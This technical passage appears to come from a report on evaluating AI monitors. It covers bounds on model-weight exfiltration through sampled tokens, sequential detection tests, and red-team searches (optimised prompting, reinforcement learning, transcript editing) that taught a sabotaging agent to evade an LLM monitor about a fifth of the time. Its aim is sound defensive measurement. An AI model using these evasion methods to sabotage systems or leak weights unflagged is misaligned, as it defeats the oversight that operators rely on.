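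The attacker knows the possible thresholds and how likely each one is, but not which is in use. It gains nothing if the detector catches it, and it completes its attack before the defender draws a new threshold. In a simulation of four connected water tanks, the defender could choose among six thresholds, with average times between false alarms ranging from 10 to 1,000,000 steps. The attacker's gain was proportional to the threshold, which rises with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. If the threshold for 10 steps allows a gain of 1, the threshold for 100 steps allows 2, and the threshold for 1,000,000 steps allows 6.

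When the defender knows what the attacker wants, the best mix in this example never uses the 10-step setting and uses the others as follows:

| Steps between false alarms | How often the defender uses it | Gain from the largest attack it would miss | Chance that attack goes undetected | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 17% | 3 | 67% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 4 | 50% | 2 |
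| 100,000 | 7% | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 33% | 6 | 33% | 2 |

An attack designed for the 10,000-step setting goes undetected if the defender has drawn that setting or a less sensitive one, which happens half the time. Its expected payoff is therefore half of 4, or 2, and all the other rows give the same result. The defender has equalized the payoffs, as at the equilibrium in Dritsoula's model, so the attacker gains nothing from a more ambitious attack.

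A fixed setting of 1,000,000 steps would let the attacker gain 6, so the random mix cuts its gain by two-thirds. Most of that improvement comes from accepting more false alarms. The mix produces a false alarm about every 285 steps on average, nearly all of them while the 100-step setting is in use. A fixed threshold with the same false-alarm rate would limit the gain to about 2.5. Randomness alone reduces the gain by roughly a fifth, from 2.5 to 2.

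The mix works only under the assumption that a detected attacker gets nothing. The attacker at the traffic lights keeps whatever damage it has done, so a chance of early detection wouldn't stop it from trying the largest attack. Umsonst and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and mostly favours the defender. They defend it for critical infrastructure, where operators would act quickly and an attacker may have spent a lot to get in.

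### Leaking a model through its answers

Stolen data is even easier to measure than water. An intruder can hide data in DNS lookups, which computers use to look up internet names and which most networks have to let through. In 2013, *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication over DNS*, by Vern Paxson and colleagues, showed how to put an upper limit on the data that could leave this way unnoticed. Lowering the limit reduces leakage but gives analysts more alerts to investigate, so the site chooses a point on a curve much like Urbina's.

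AI companies have a similar problem because they can't stop their servers from sending out text. An attacker who took over a server could hide parts of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in ordinary-looking answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculate how much could leak this way without detection.

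A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Running the same model with the same prompt and seed should give the same answer, so the company can have a trusted server re-run a random sample of answers and compare them token by token. A few tokens will differ even on an honest server, because computers round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which can change the pick when two tokens are nearly tied. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2% of tokens were near-ties of this kind. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can only change tokens in ways that look like this honest variation.

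If the trusted server would accept *m* different tokens at some position, the attacker's choice among them can carry at most

log₂ *m* bits

of stolen data. That is zero bits if only one token is acceptable and one bit if two are. If any token in a vocabulary of 128,000 were acceptable, it would be 17 bits. Adding up the limits for every position gives the most that any attack could leak, however cleverly it hid the data.

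Rinberg and colleagues measured the limit on four models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, checking reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the unchecked amount. This slows theft by a factor of at least 200, so a theft that would have taken two days takes more than a year.

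The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate as below 1%, but its list of contributions gives it as 0.01%. The rate appears to be per token. If so, and if errors were independent, a rate of 0.01% would mean at least one false alarm in about 5% of 500-token answers, while 1% would mean at least one in more than 99% of them.

Checking takes fairly little compute. The trusted server can process a finished answer in a single pass, which is typically three to ten times as fast as writing it, and it only needs to check a sample of answers. If a company sends out 500 million answers a day and 1% of them carry stolen data, a random sample of 0.02% would contain about 1,000 of those.

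### What the leakage bound assumes

The bound holds only if the attacker has no other way to get the weights out, such as varying the timing of answers or copying the weights to a laptop. The attacker must also be unable to tamper with the trusted server or the logs, or to find out which answers the company will check. Protecting the trusted server may be hardest, because whoever broke into the first server could try the same method on this one. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping it almost entirely disconnected from other networks, which is possible because it doesn't have to answer customers quickly.

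A more serious weakness is that the attacker may choose the prompts. Rinberg and colleagues' threat model allows this, but they measured the 0.5% on ordinary conversations. A prompt that produced many close calls would let the attacker leak data faster. The formula would still give a correct limit for that prompt, but the limit would be higher and the slowdown less than 200-fold. They say it is an open question how much higher the limit could go.

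The check also detects only tampering with the server's choice of tokens. If the model itself put a secret in its answers, the trusted copy would do the same, and their answers would match. The bound therefore applies to a thief who controls the server but not to a misaligned model that leaks information on purpose.

### Adding up evidence across answers

Rinberg and colleagues score each token and leave the company to decide when to raise an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tests the simplest rule, which is to raise an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. A company that relied on this rule would have a theoretical limit on leakage, but the alarm would be useless in practice. In tests on streams of 250 answers, the rule raised false alarms on at least 98% of the harmless streams and missed every stream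 from one of the two simulated attackers.

In October 2026 they proposed a replacement that adds up evidence over many answers, much as the cumulative test does in a plant. For each answer, it checks whether the server departed from the re-run at a point where the choice between tokens wasn't close. Suppose this happens in 10% of harmless answers. The evidence starts at 1. Each answer with such a departure multiplies it by 2.8, for example, and each answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. On harmless traffic the average multiplier is

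0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the evidence has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that it has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the company keeps watching. The test raises an alarm at 200. After an allowance for errors in measuring the normal rate, the chance of any false alarm, ever, is at most 1%.

If an attack raised the share of answers with such departures from 10% to 30%, the evidence would reach 200 after about 35 answers. If it raised the share only to 15%, reaching 200 would take about 430 answers, even with the best multipliers. The real test adjusts its multipliers as it goes and averages seven versions with different definitions of a close choice.

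When the attacker didn't know the seed, the test caught every stream on all four models, typically within 6 to 14 answers. This attacker leaked 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. An attacker who knew the seed could leak more slowly and was much harder to catch. The table gives three leak rates for each model, in bits per token, with the share of attack streams the test caught within 250 answers.

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
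|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007: 0% caught | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010: 6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |

The test did badly on the last two models because their output varies more even without an attack, which makes an attacker's changes harder to detect. About 1.7% of their unattacked tokens differed from the re-run, compared with about 0.5% for the other two. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, and small rounding differences may change which parts they use. Four models are too few to confirm this cause. A company could still lower the frontier by making its servers' arithmetic more consistent, or by keeping the seed away from the part of the server that an attacker is most likely to control.

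The test raised no false alarms on harmless streams, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built all the harmless streams for each model by resampling the same 250 answers. The 1% guarantee also assumes that the prompts, the model and the hardware stay as they were when the company measured the normal rate. If customers started asking different questions, the company would have to measure that rate again.

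### Why a slowdown doesn't protect small secrets

The undetected leaks are tiny compared with a model's weights. Rinberg and colleagues consider a one-terabyte model and about a terabyte of outgoing text a day. At four bytes per token, that is 250 billion tokens a day. The fastest leak that the test missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, stealing the model would take nearly three years even if every answer carried stolen data, and by then the model would probably be obsolete. Part of the weights would also be worth much less than all of them, so the thief is in a similar position to Collins's backchannel attacker, who wins only once the whole file is out.

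At the same rate, a 256-bit encryption key needs only about 8,500 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length in the experiment. The 250 answers in one undetected stream could have carried about 2,100 bits, enough for eight such keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also conclude that such a low rate may hinder the theft of a whole model but not of small secrets.

A 200-fold slowdown stretches a one-day transfer to almost seven months, but a one-second transfer still takes less than three and a half minutes. The slowdown protects a secret only if the secret loses its value, or someone discovers the break-in, before the transfer finishes. Passwords, keys and short private documents rarely lose their value that quickly, so a company has to keep them off any server that an attacker might use to leak data slowly.

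## Estimating the frontier by search when the attacker is a language model

The limit on leaked model weights could be calculated because a trusted server could work out every token that would pass the check at each position in an answer. When an AI agent sabotages a software project, it can write any code and any explanation of it, over hundreds of steps, and no calculation shows which of the possible transcripts a monitor would flag. Testers therefore have to generate attacks, try them against the monitor and keep the best ones.

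### Why free-form text has no formula

To calculate a frontier for text, a tester would need a precise description of every transcript that does a given amount of harm, and a way to work out the monitor's response to all of them at once. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) explains why testers of language-model filters have neither. With images, a tester can define the possible attacks as all pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. Text has no equivalent, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while changing every word can preserve it. The usual proof methods also fail on large language models, because the methods' approximation errors grow with each layer until the result is too loose to be useful.

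Kezins and colleagues avoided both problems by working with a filter's activations instead of its input. They recorded the activations that 10,000 toxic texts produced just before the filter's final step, drew boundaries around them and calculated whether the final step would block everything inside. In all three filters they tested, some points inside the boundaries would get through. But they couldn't turn those points back into text, so the result doesn't show whether any real message could produce such activations.

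Other proofs apply directly to text but cover only restricted changes, such as replacing some of the tokens or adding more at the end. They also require a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million random samples for each of 50 prompts per configuration, and the full set of tests took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors.

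Calculation still works when a language model's attack can be reduced to a number. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) studies a team of robots, directed by language models, that measures every cell of a grid and pools the results into a map. One compromised robot adds errors to its measurements, and its neighbours can re-measure a cell, but doing so reduces their own surveying. Because the attack consists only of the size of each error, a standard optimisation method gives an upper limit on how much the robot can distort the map for a given number of extra alarms. The limit depends on how often the honest robots re-measure, which was unpredictable when language models made that decision.

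### An estimate that flatters the monitor

Every attack a tester finds shows that the adversary can do at least that well. If one attack has an effectiveness of 60 and a stealth of 0.5, then *F*(0.5) is at least 60, but a better attack that nobody has found could make it 95. Write *F̂* for the frontier of the attacks found so far. Leaving aside measurement error,

*F̂*(*s*) ≤ *F*(*s*) at every level of stealth *s*

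The estimate can therefore show that a monitor falls short of a standard, but not that it meets one.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument about image classifiers. It calls the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack that the tester used. The gap can be large. One defence had 75% accuracy under the attacks in its original evaluation, and a stronger search cut that to 0%.

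Unequal search effort also distorts comparisons between monitors. If a tester spends a month attacking one monitor and a week attacking another, the second may have the lower estimated frontier only because the tester spent less time looking for strong attacks. A fair comparison requires the same attack budget for both monitors, with attacks adapted to each.

### Running the search

The tester first fixes the tasks and the false-alarm budget. Each task pairs an ordinary request with a harmful goal, and the budget determines the monitor's threshold, which stays the same throughout the search. If the tasks or the threshold changed partway through, the frontier could move for reasons unrelated to the attacks.

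The tester next chooses attack policies, which are procedures that produce attacks for a given test task. It helps to have several that work in different ways. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, warn that running many nearly identical attacks adds little. In an experiment described in *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*, AISI ran two kinds of automated search against the same monitor, three times each, with 150,000 queries per run. Independent sampling got the monitor's suspicion score down to 14, 15 and 18 out of 100. A search that built on its own earlier results reached 3 every time, once in under 5,000 steps. Taking the lowest of many noisy scores exaggerates the difference somewhat, but a tester who had used only independent sampling would have greatly overestimated this monitor.

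Developing an attack takes feedback, which should come from proxy monitors, or substitutes for the monitor under test (the target). AISI's search used the target's own scores, but AISI points out that a deployed agent couldn't do that. Keeping the target out of the search also keeps attacks fitted to its random quirks from determining the final score. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a substitute as similar to the target as possible. Even so, using proxies is likely to make the target look better, because an adversary who could query it directly might do better.

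When attacks transfer poorly from one model to another, a monitor can look stronger than it is. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) controls for this by taking attacks developed on Mistral-7B and using them unchanged on Qwen2.5-7B with no monitor. Only 12% to 32% of them still drew a harmful answer, depending on the type of attack. Without that comparison, a reader might have credited the monitor with stopping the rest. In a similar test in *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), 15% of attacks succeeded when moved to a different model.

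The tester then scores the attacks on the target and records effectiveness and stealth at each search budget, meaning the effort spent on improving attacks before scoring the monitor. Counting effort in attempts can mislead because some attempts cost far more than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead. They attacked the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B with three published methods, allowing ten steps each:

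| Attack method | Success within ten steps | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 97% | 39 |
| Ready-made templates | 94% | 23 |
| Gradient-based search | 73% | 400 |

Rewriting looks slightly better than templates if an attacker counts steps, and clearly worse if it pays for computing.

The tester keeps only the recorded attacks that no other attack beats on both stealth and effectiveness. For example, the tester drops an attack with a stealth of 0.08 and an effectiveness of 60 if another has 0.10 and 70, but keeps one with 0.40 and 30 because neither of the others is as stealthy. The remaining attacks form the estimated frontier.

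Finally, the tester plots how the frontier moves as the budget grows. In this invented example, each number is the greatest effectiveness found so far at the stealth shown:

| Monitor queries | Stealth 0.1 | Stealth 0.3 | Stealth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 71 | 50 | 0 |

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the effort and checking whether the results improve. By that test, the search has levelled off at a stealth of 0.1 but not at 0.3. It has found no attacks at 0.5, which could mean that none exist or that the search never made progress.

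When the extra effort consists only of retries, a tester can sometimes predict the rest of the curve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the rule

success within *N* tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success within *n* tries) × (*n* / *N*)^*α*

where *α* depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and *α* is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000. Their predictions for 1,000 tries, made from 100, were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found an attack that did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The rule assumes that the attacker keeps using the same method, so it can't predict what happens when a search discovers a new one.

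### Four ways of attacking one monitor

The most detailed measurement of this kind for an AI agent's monitor comes from Griffin and colleagues, who published it in November 2026. OpenAI gave them the instructions for a monitor it had previously used, and they ran the monitor with GPT-5.4 as its underlying model. The monitor works offline and reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The agent was Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model that they could retrain.

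They used 30 tasks in which the agent manages a company's cloud infrastructure and has one of six harmful goals, such as switching off a login-security rule. Tasks and monitor stayed fixed, and only the method of generating attacks varied:

- basic prompting, which instructs the agent to pursue the harmful goal
- optimised prompting, which improves those instructions over two rounds
- reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model with rewards for succeeding unflagged
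- transcript editing, which rewrites records of attacks that have already succeeded

All the feedback came from proxy monitors. The reinforcement learning started with Qwen 3.8 27B and later switched to a faster model, GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.4 was used only to score the results. The miss rate below is the share of successful attacks that GPT-5.4 did not flag.

| Method | Search effort | Miss rate | Success on the harmful goal |
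|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompting | None | 0.2% | 79% |
| Optimised prompting | One round | 1.3% | 78% |
| Optimised prompting | Two rounds | 6.4% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 0.5% | 75% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5,472 training runs | 5.1% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,887 training runs | 11.6% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 16,445 training runs | 20.4% | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning | 21,839 training runs | 20.8% | 83% |
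| Transcript editing | None | 0.3% | 100%, by selection |
| Transcript editing | 50 edits per transcript | 18.7% | 100%, by selection |
| Transcript editing | 100 edits per transcript | 23.0% | 100%, by selection |
| Transcript editing | 150 edits per transcript | 22.7% | 100%, by selection |

Reinforcement learning starts at 0.5% instead of 0.2% because it began from a different set of instructions, taken from an earlier project. A tester who used only those two existing sets of instructions would have reported that the monitor missed at most one successful attack in 200. After more search, the same monitor missed more than one in five on the same tasks. Each row is based on 100 to 270 transcripts, so the larger miss rates could be off by about ten percentage points.

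Griffin and colleagues show how far a search can move one monitor's miss rate, but they don't report a false-alarm rate, so nobody can use their results to rank that monitor against another.

### Stealth without a visible price

Unlike the smuggler, who had to carry less to have a better chance of getting through, these attackers became stealthier without becoming less effective. Training raised the agent's chance of going unflagged from 0.5% to 20.8% and slightly increased its success rate. Optimised prompting raised the miss rate to 6.4% and left success at 79%. The early attacks were well below the frontier, and the search moved towards it instead of along it.

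The agent therefore achieved a one-in-five chance of going unflagged with no measurable loss of success. It might still have to give up some success to evade the monitor more often. Neither prompting nor training reached an average miss rate of 50%, for example, so the results don't show how much success, if any, an attacker would lose at that level.

The success rate was also a coarse measure of whether stealth made attacks less effective. Creating a backdoor administrator role, one of the six goals, almost never succeeded, which capped the average at about 83%. After training, the agent achieved the other five goals in nearly 99% of runs, so harder goals might have forced it to choose between succeeding and staying hidden. Each goal was pass or fail, so a stealthier attack that did less damage would have counted the same. Griffin and colleagues also counted attacks regardless of whether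 the agent finished the user's ordinary request, so it could have sacrificed performance on that request to stay hidden.

The 100% for transcript editing describes the original attacks, because Griffin and colleagues edited only transcripts in which the attack had already succeeded and didn't run the edited actions. A judging model compared each edited version with the original and marked it down if the attack no longer seemed likely to work. Some edited attacks might still fail, so the effectiveness corresponding to the 23.0% is unknown, and the 23.0% can't be placed on the frontier as if the attack always worked.

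The averages also hide large differences between goals. These are the miss rates at the end of each search for the five goals that agents regularly achieved:

| Harmful goal | Optimised prompting | Reinforcement learning | Transcript editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a login-security rule | 0% | 0% | **74%** |
| Lift a storage restriction | 9% | **33%** | 2% |
| Lift the same restriction for a research unit | 8% | **22%** | 0% |
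| Exempt servers from a network check | 9% | 17% | **45%** |
| Open restricted units to the internet | 6% | **33%** | 0% |

Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each test case instead of the best attack on average, because an adversary can choose the method that suits each task. The bold figures average about 42%, nearly twice the best result for any single method. That average is too high to be a reliable estimate, since two of the five figures come from edited transcripts, and picking the largest of several noisy results inflates the average. But it suggests that reinforcement learning and transcript editing found different weaknesses, so dropping either would have lowered the estimated frontier.

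### The same attacks in a second environment

Griffin and colleagues repeated the test on LinuxArena, a set of software development tasks. They edited LinuxArena transcripts directly, again with feedback only from proxies, but did not use LinuxArena to develop the prompts or train the attacking model. The table gives miss rates at the end of each search for GPT-5.4 and Qwen, both running the same monitoring instructions.

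| Method | Infrastructure, GPT-5.4 | Infrastructure, Qwen | LinuxArena, GPT-5.4 | LinuxArena, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised prompting | 6.4% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 36.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 20.4% | 0.2% | 30.3% |
| Transcript editing | 22.7% | 16.0% | 16.2% | 27.9% |

Against GPT-5.4, basic prompting scored zero on LinuxArena, and reinforcement learning never got above 0.7%. Transcript editing, the only method that searched on LinuxArena itself, reached 16.2%. Near-zero scores at every search budget therefore don't show that the search has levelled off. Most of the 16.2% came from one harmful goal, suppressing audits, on which the monitor missed 37% of the edited attacks, compared with 4% and 0% on two others. No agent stole model weights, so there is no miss rate for that goal.

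The attacks carried over to LinuxArena when Qwen was the monitor, and to GPT-5.4 on infrastructure tasks. They failed only when both the environment and the monitor were new. A tester who changes only one of the two at a time could easily miss this failure.

Results from LinuxArena also weakly suggest that stealth may reduce effectiveness. Against Qwen, reinforcement learning raised the miss rate from 12.3% to a peak of 34.5%, while success on the harmful goal fell from 54% to 46%. With about 200 runs at each stage, the fall in success could be due to chance.

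### Has the search levelled off?

On infrastructure tasks, reinforcement learning fails the doubling test because GPT-5.4's miss rate rose from 11.6% to 20.8% as the number of training runs roughly doubled from 10,887 to 21,839, even though the last stage of training added only 0.4 percentage points. The last 50 edits in transcript editing added nothing to the miss rate, but applying the doubling test would require a result at 200 edits. Optimised prompting made most of its gains in its last round and shows no sign of levelling off.

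The results against Qwen are another reason for doubt. Its miss rate on infrastructure tasks rose from 13.8% to 20.4% over the last stage of training, and from 14.3% to 16.0% over the last 50 edits. The attacks kept improving against this proxy after they had stopped improving against GPT-5.4. One would expect this if the search had started to exploit quirks that the target doesn't share. Uesato and colleagues warn that attacks developed on a substitute may never find the target's own weaknesses, however long the search runs. The curve may therefore have flattened because these proxies stopped being useful, and the true frontier may lie above it.

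Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that optimising directly against GPT-5.4 could produce stronger attacks. They also note that their agent was weaker than the monitor, while most frontier companies deploy agents at least as capable as their monitors. A stronger agent might have found stronger attacks with the same budget.

### When a search finds nothing

Griffin and colleagues had little success against this monitor for several weeks before three methods worked. Their early reinforcement learning runs either failed to improve the attacking model or made it worse, and the published results come from the first run that made any progress. If they had run out of time a month earlier, they might have truthfully reported a miss rate of 0.5% and a serious effort to raise it. The search budgets leave out the time spent on failed attempts, since they count only the training runs and edits in the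 successful searches.

Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks very often fail because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether a failed search would have found the weakness if it existed.

How much a failed search should reassure a tester depends on how likely it was to find a serious weakness if one existed. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a monitor has such a weakness. If the search would find it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 5%. If the search would find it only 40% of the time, the probability falls only to 37.5%, and the tester has learned very little from weeks of work.

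Testers can estimate the chance that a search misses a working attack by running the same search on a system known to be weak. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on defences that others have already broken, or on models built to be breakable. For a monitor, this could mean a version with a deliberate gap in its instructions. If the search doesn't find that gap, its failure to find attacks on the real monitor is not good evidence that the monitor is secure.

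Image researchers can also check an attack by removing all limits on the attacker and confirming that it then always succeeds. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that this check did not carry over directly to language models, because even unlimited automated attacks often failed without a lot of manual work. When testing monitors, a partial substitute is to switch the monitor off. Every attack then goes unflagged, so the test measures only whether the agent can do the harm at all.

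## Sample size, uncertainty and the bias from picking the best attack

A tester can run each attack only a limited number of times, so every point on the estimated frontier could be off by chance, however good the search for attacks is. The margin of error is easiest to calculate for a monitor that catches every attack.

### No misses doesn't mean a miss rate of zero

Suppose a monitor flags all of 200 independent attacks. If its true miss rate were 1.5%, it would do this well only about 5% of the time, because 0.985^200 is about 0.05. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1.5%. For *n* attacks with no misses, the upper limit is

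1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 / *n*

| Claim about the miss rate | Attacks needed with no misses | Attacks needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A monitor's true miss rate has to be well below the claimed maximum for it to have a good chance of passing. With a true miss rate of 0.02%, a fifth of that maximum, it would catch all 2,995 attacks only 55% of the time.

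Some standard methods give no margin of error when a monitor misses no attacks. On LinuxArena, the monitor that Griffin and colleagues tested flagged all of the roughly 125 successful attacks from basic prompting, and their published interval for the miss rate runs from 0.0% to 0.0%. They calculated it by resampling the results, which can't produce a miss if the original results contain none. The formula above gives an upper limit of 2.4%, assuming the attacks were independent.

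*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing agents that operate phone apps, recommends the Wilson interval, a standard formula that keeps a sensible width near 0% and 100%. In its simulations with three attempts per task, the Wilson interval contained the true success rate about 95% of the time, compared with only 25% for the usual textbook interval.

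### Picking the best attack inflates the result

Suppose a tester tries 20 attacks 50 times each, and each attack has a true 5% chance of going unflagged on any try. A single attack has about a 10% chance of going unflagged five or more times in 50. The chance that at least one of the 20 attacks does is 89%. If the tester reports only the best attack, its observed rate will average about 11%, more than twice the true rate.

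| Attacks tried | Trials per attack | Average rate of the best-looking attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5% |
| 20 | 50 | 11% |
| 200 | 50 | 15% |
| 20 | 500 | 7% |

Overestimating the adversary can be misleading even though it seems cautious, because the size of the overestimate depends on how many attacks the tester tried. A monitor that faced 200 attacks would look worse than an identical one that faced 20. A graph of results against search budget could also keep rising even if the search had found no truly better attacks.

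A frontier has the same problem at every level of stealth. An attack with a true stealth of 0.25 has about a 25% chance of scoring 0.3 or more in 50 trials. If a search produces 20 such attacks, at least one will almost certainly appear to meet a requirement of 0.3, and its effectiveness will count towards *F̂*(0.3). So the rule that the estimated frontier can't be above the true one holds only if the tester deals with this bias.

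### Choosing on one sample and scoring on another

The remedy is to choose the attacks on one sample, then score them unchanged on a new one. Luck in the first sample doesn't carry over to the second, so the 20 equal attacks would average 5% again. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026), a study of how numbers leak across linked prompts, did this after its developers had scored some attackers on their test set several times. They stopped changing the attackers, generated 300 new test cases and confirmed the main result on the first 60.

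This leaves fewer trials for finding the best attack. Suppose the tester can run 1,000 trials, and one of the 20 attacks has a true unflagged rate of 10% while the other 19 each have a true rate of 5%.

| Plan | Chance of picking the best attack | Average reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 trials each, report the highest rate | 37% | 13% |
| 25 trials each, then 500 fresh trials of the winner | 24% | 6% |

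The true answer is 10%, so the usual plan overestimates it and the split plan underestimates it. The split plan still gives an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen attack performs, accurate to about two percentage points, and on average it doesn't overstate the frontier.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies the same bias in experiments that companies run to choose between options such as two versions of a web page. It also considers cross-fitting, in which the tester chooses the best option on one half of the data and scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. In the paper's simulations, cross-fitting removed the bias best when the options were about equally good. When one option was far better, the uncorrected result did best because luck rarely changed which option won.

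The fresh sample should differ from the first in whatever way the claim requires. Griffin and colleagues tested their attacks on a monitor they had not used to develop them, but most of their infrastructure results come from the same tasks they used for development, so those results are weaker evidence about new tasks.

### Repeated runs of one task

The calculations so far assume independent trials. Six attempts at the same task aren't independent, because an easy opportunity to hide an attack is there in all six. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the usual correction, which comes from survey research. With *B* runs of each task,

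effective sample size = total runs / (1 + *ρ* × (*B* − 1))

where *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If *ρ* is 0.2, 180 runs spread over 30 tasks are worth only 90 independent ones. Running the same 30 tasks thousands of times would never be worth more than 150, which is enough to support a claim of a miss rate below 2% but not below 1%. A claim of 0.1% would take about 600 different tasks, however often the tester ran each one. These figures are rough, since nobody knows *ρ* precisely before the test, but they show why it is usually better to add tasks than to repeat them.

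### Resampling tasks, transcripts and verdicts

The hierarchical bootstrap accounts for this dependence without a formula. For their 30 infrastructure tasks, Griffin and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Draw 30 tasks at random from the original 30, allowing repeats.
2. For each task drawn, draw the same number of transcripts as it originally had, again allowing repeats.
3. For each transcript, redraw the monitor's verdicts in the same way, since a language model can judge the same transcript differently on different occasions.
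4. Calculate the miss rate, then repeat the whole process 2,000 times.

The interval is the middle 95% of the 2,000 miss rates. The final reinforcement learning attacker had a measured miss rate of 20.8%, with an interval of 12.5% to 29.6%. If its roughly 149 successful attacks had been independent, the interval would have been about 15% to 28%. The actual interval is as wide as one from roughly 85 independent attacks.

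Leaving out a level of resampling can make the interval far too narrow. In D'Oro and colleagues' simulations, a bootstrap that resampled only repeated attempts produced intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the app's data and appearance as well raised this to 56%, and resampling tasks too raised it to 95%. The method can also make intervals unnecessarily wide, as Anglin found when each group contained only about three cases.

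### Results vary greatly between harmful goals

The miss rates for individual goals have wide intervals, but some of the intervals are still far apart:

| Harmful goal | Reinforcement learning | Transcript editing |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a login-security rule | 0% (no misses) | 74% (50% to 96%) |
| Lift a storage restriction | 33% (13% to 55%) | 2% (0% to 8%) |
| Lift the same restriction for a research unit | 22% (7% to 38%) | 0% (no misses) |
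| Exempt servers from a network check | 17% (4% to 31%) | 45% (20% to 68%) |
| Open restricted units to the internet | 33% (11% to 57%) | 0% (no misses) |

Each figure rests on about 20 to 30 transcripts, so even the zeros are compatible with true rates of roughly 10% to 14%.

The 12.5% to 29.6% interval applies to other tasks with much the same mix of goals. To predict the average for new kinds of sabotage, the tester would have to treat the five goals as a very small sample. Using their five reinforcement-learning rates as the data points gives an interval of about 4% to 38%. A company that cares about one particular harm should test that harm directly, because it can learn very little about it from the average.

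### An uncertain threshold shifts the whole frontier

The tester also estimates the false-alarm rate from a sample. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and, for each one, set a threshold that flagged at most 5% of its harmless cases. About half of the thresholds had actual false-alarm rates above 5%.

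The error is largest at strict settings. *FARE* (2026), a paper on detecting swapped image generators, calculates that a threshold set to flag 0.1% of 10,000 harmless images could have a true false-positive rate anywhere from 0.048% to 0.171%. By the same calculation, a threshold that flags 10 of 1,000 harmless transcripts could have a true rate of about 0.5% to 1.7%. If the true rate is 1.7%, every attack will look less stealthy than it would at 1%, and the whole frontier will be too low. Running more attacks does not correct this error.

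A tester who wants to be confident of staying within the budget can set a stricter threshold. The strictest one the sample can provide is the highest score among its *m* harmless transcripts. Its true false-alarm rate exceeds a budget *α* only if all *m* transcripts scored below the cut-off for *α*, which has a probability of (1 − *α*)^*m*. This is the same formula as for a monitor with no misses, so the minimum sample sizes are the same: 299 harmless transcripts for a 1% budget, 2,995 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%.

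The harmless cases used to set a threshold must be independent too. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read an agent's activations. In one setting, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases and declined to set a threshold, because even a 10% false-alarm budget needs 29. In another, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases. A larger sample may not prevent that kind of error if the new cases differ from the old ones.

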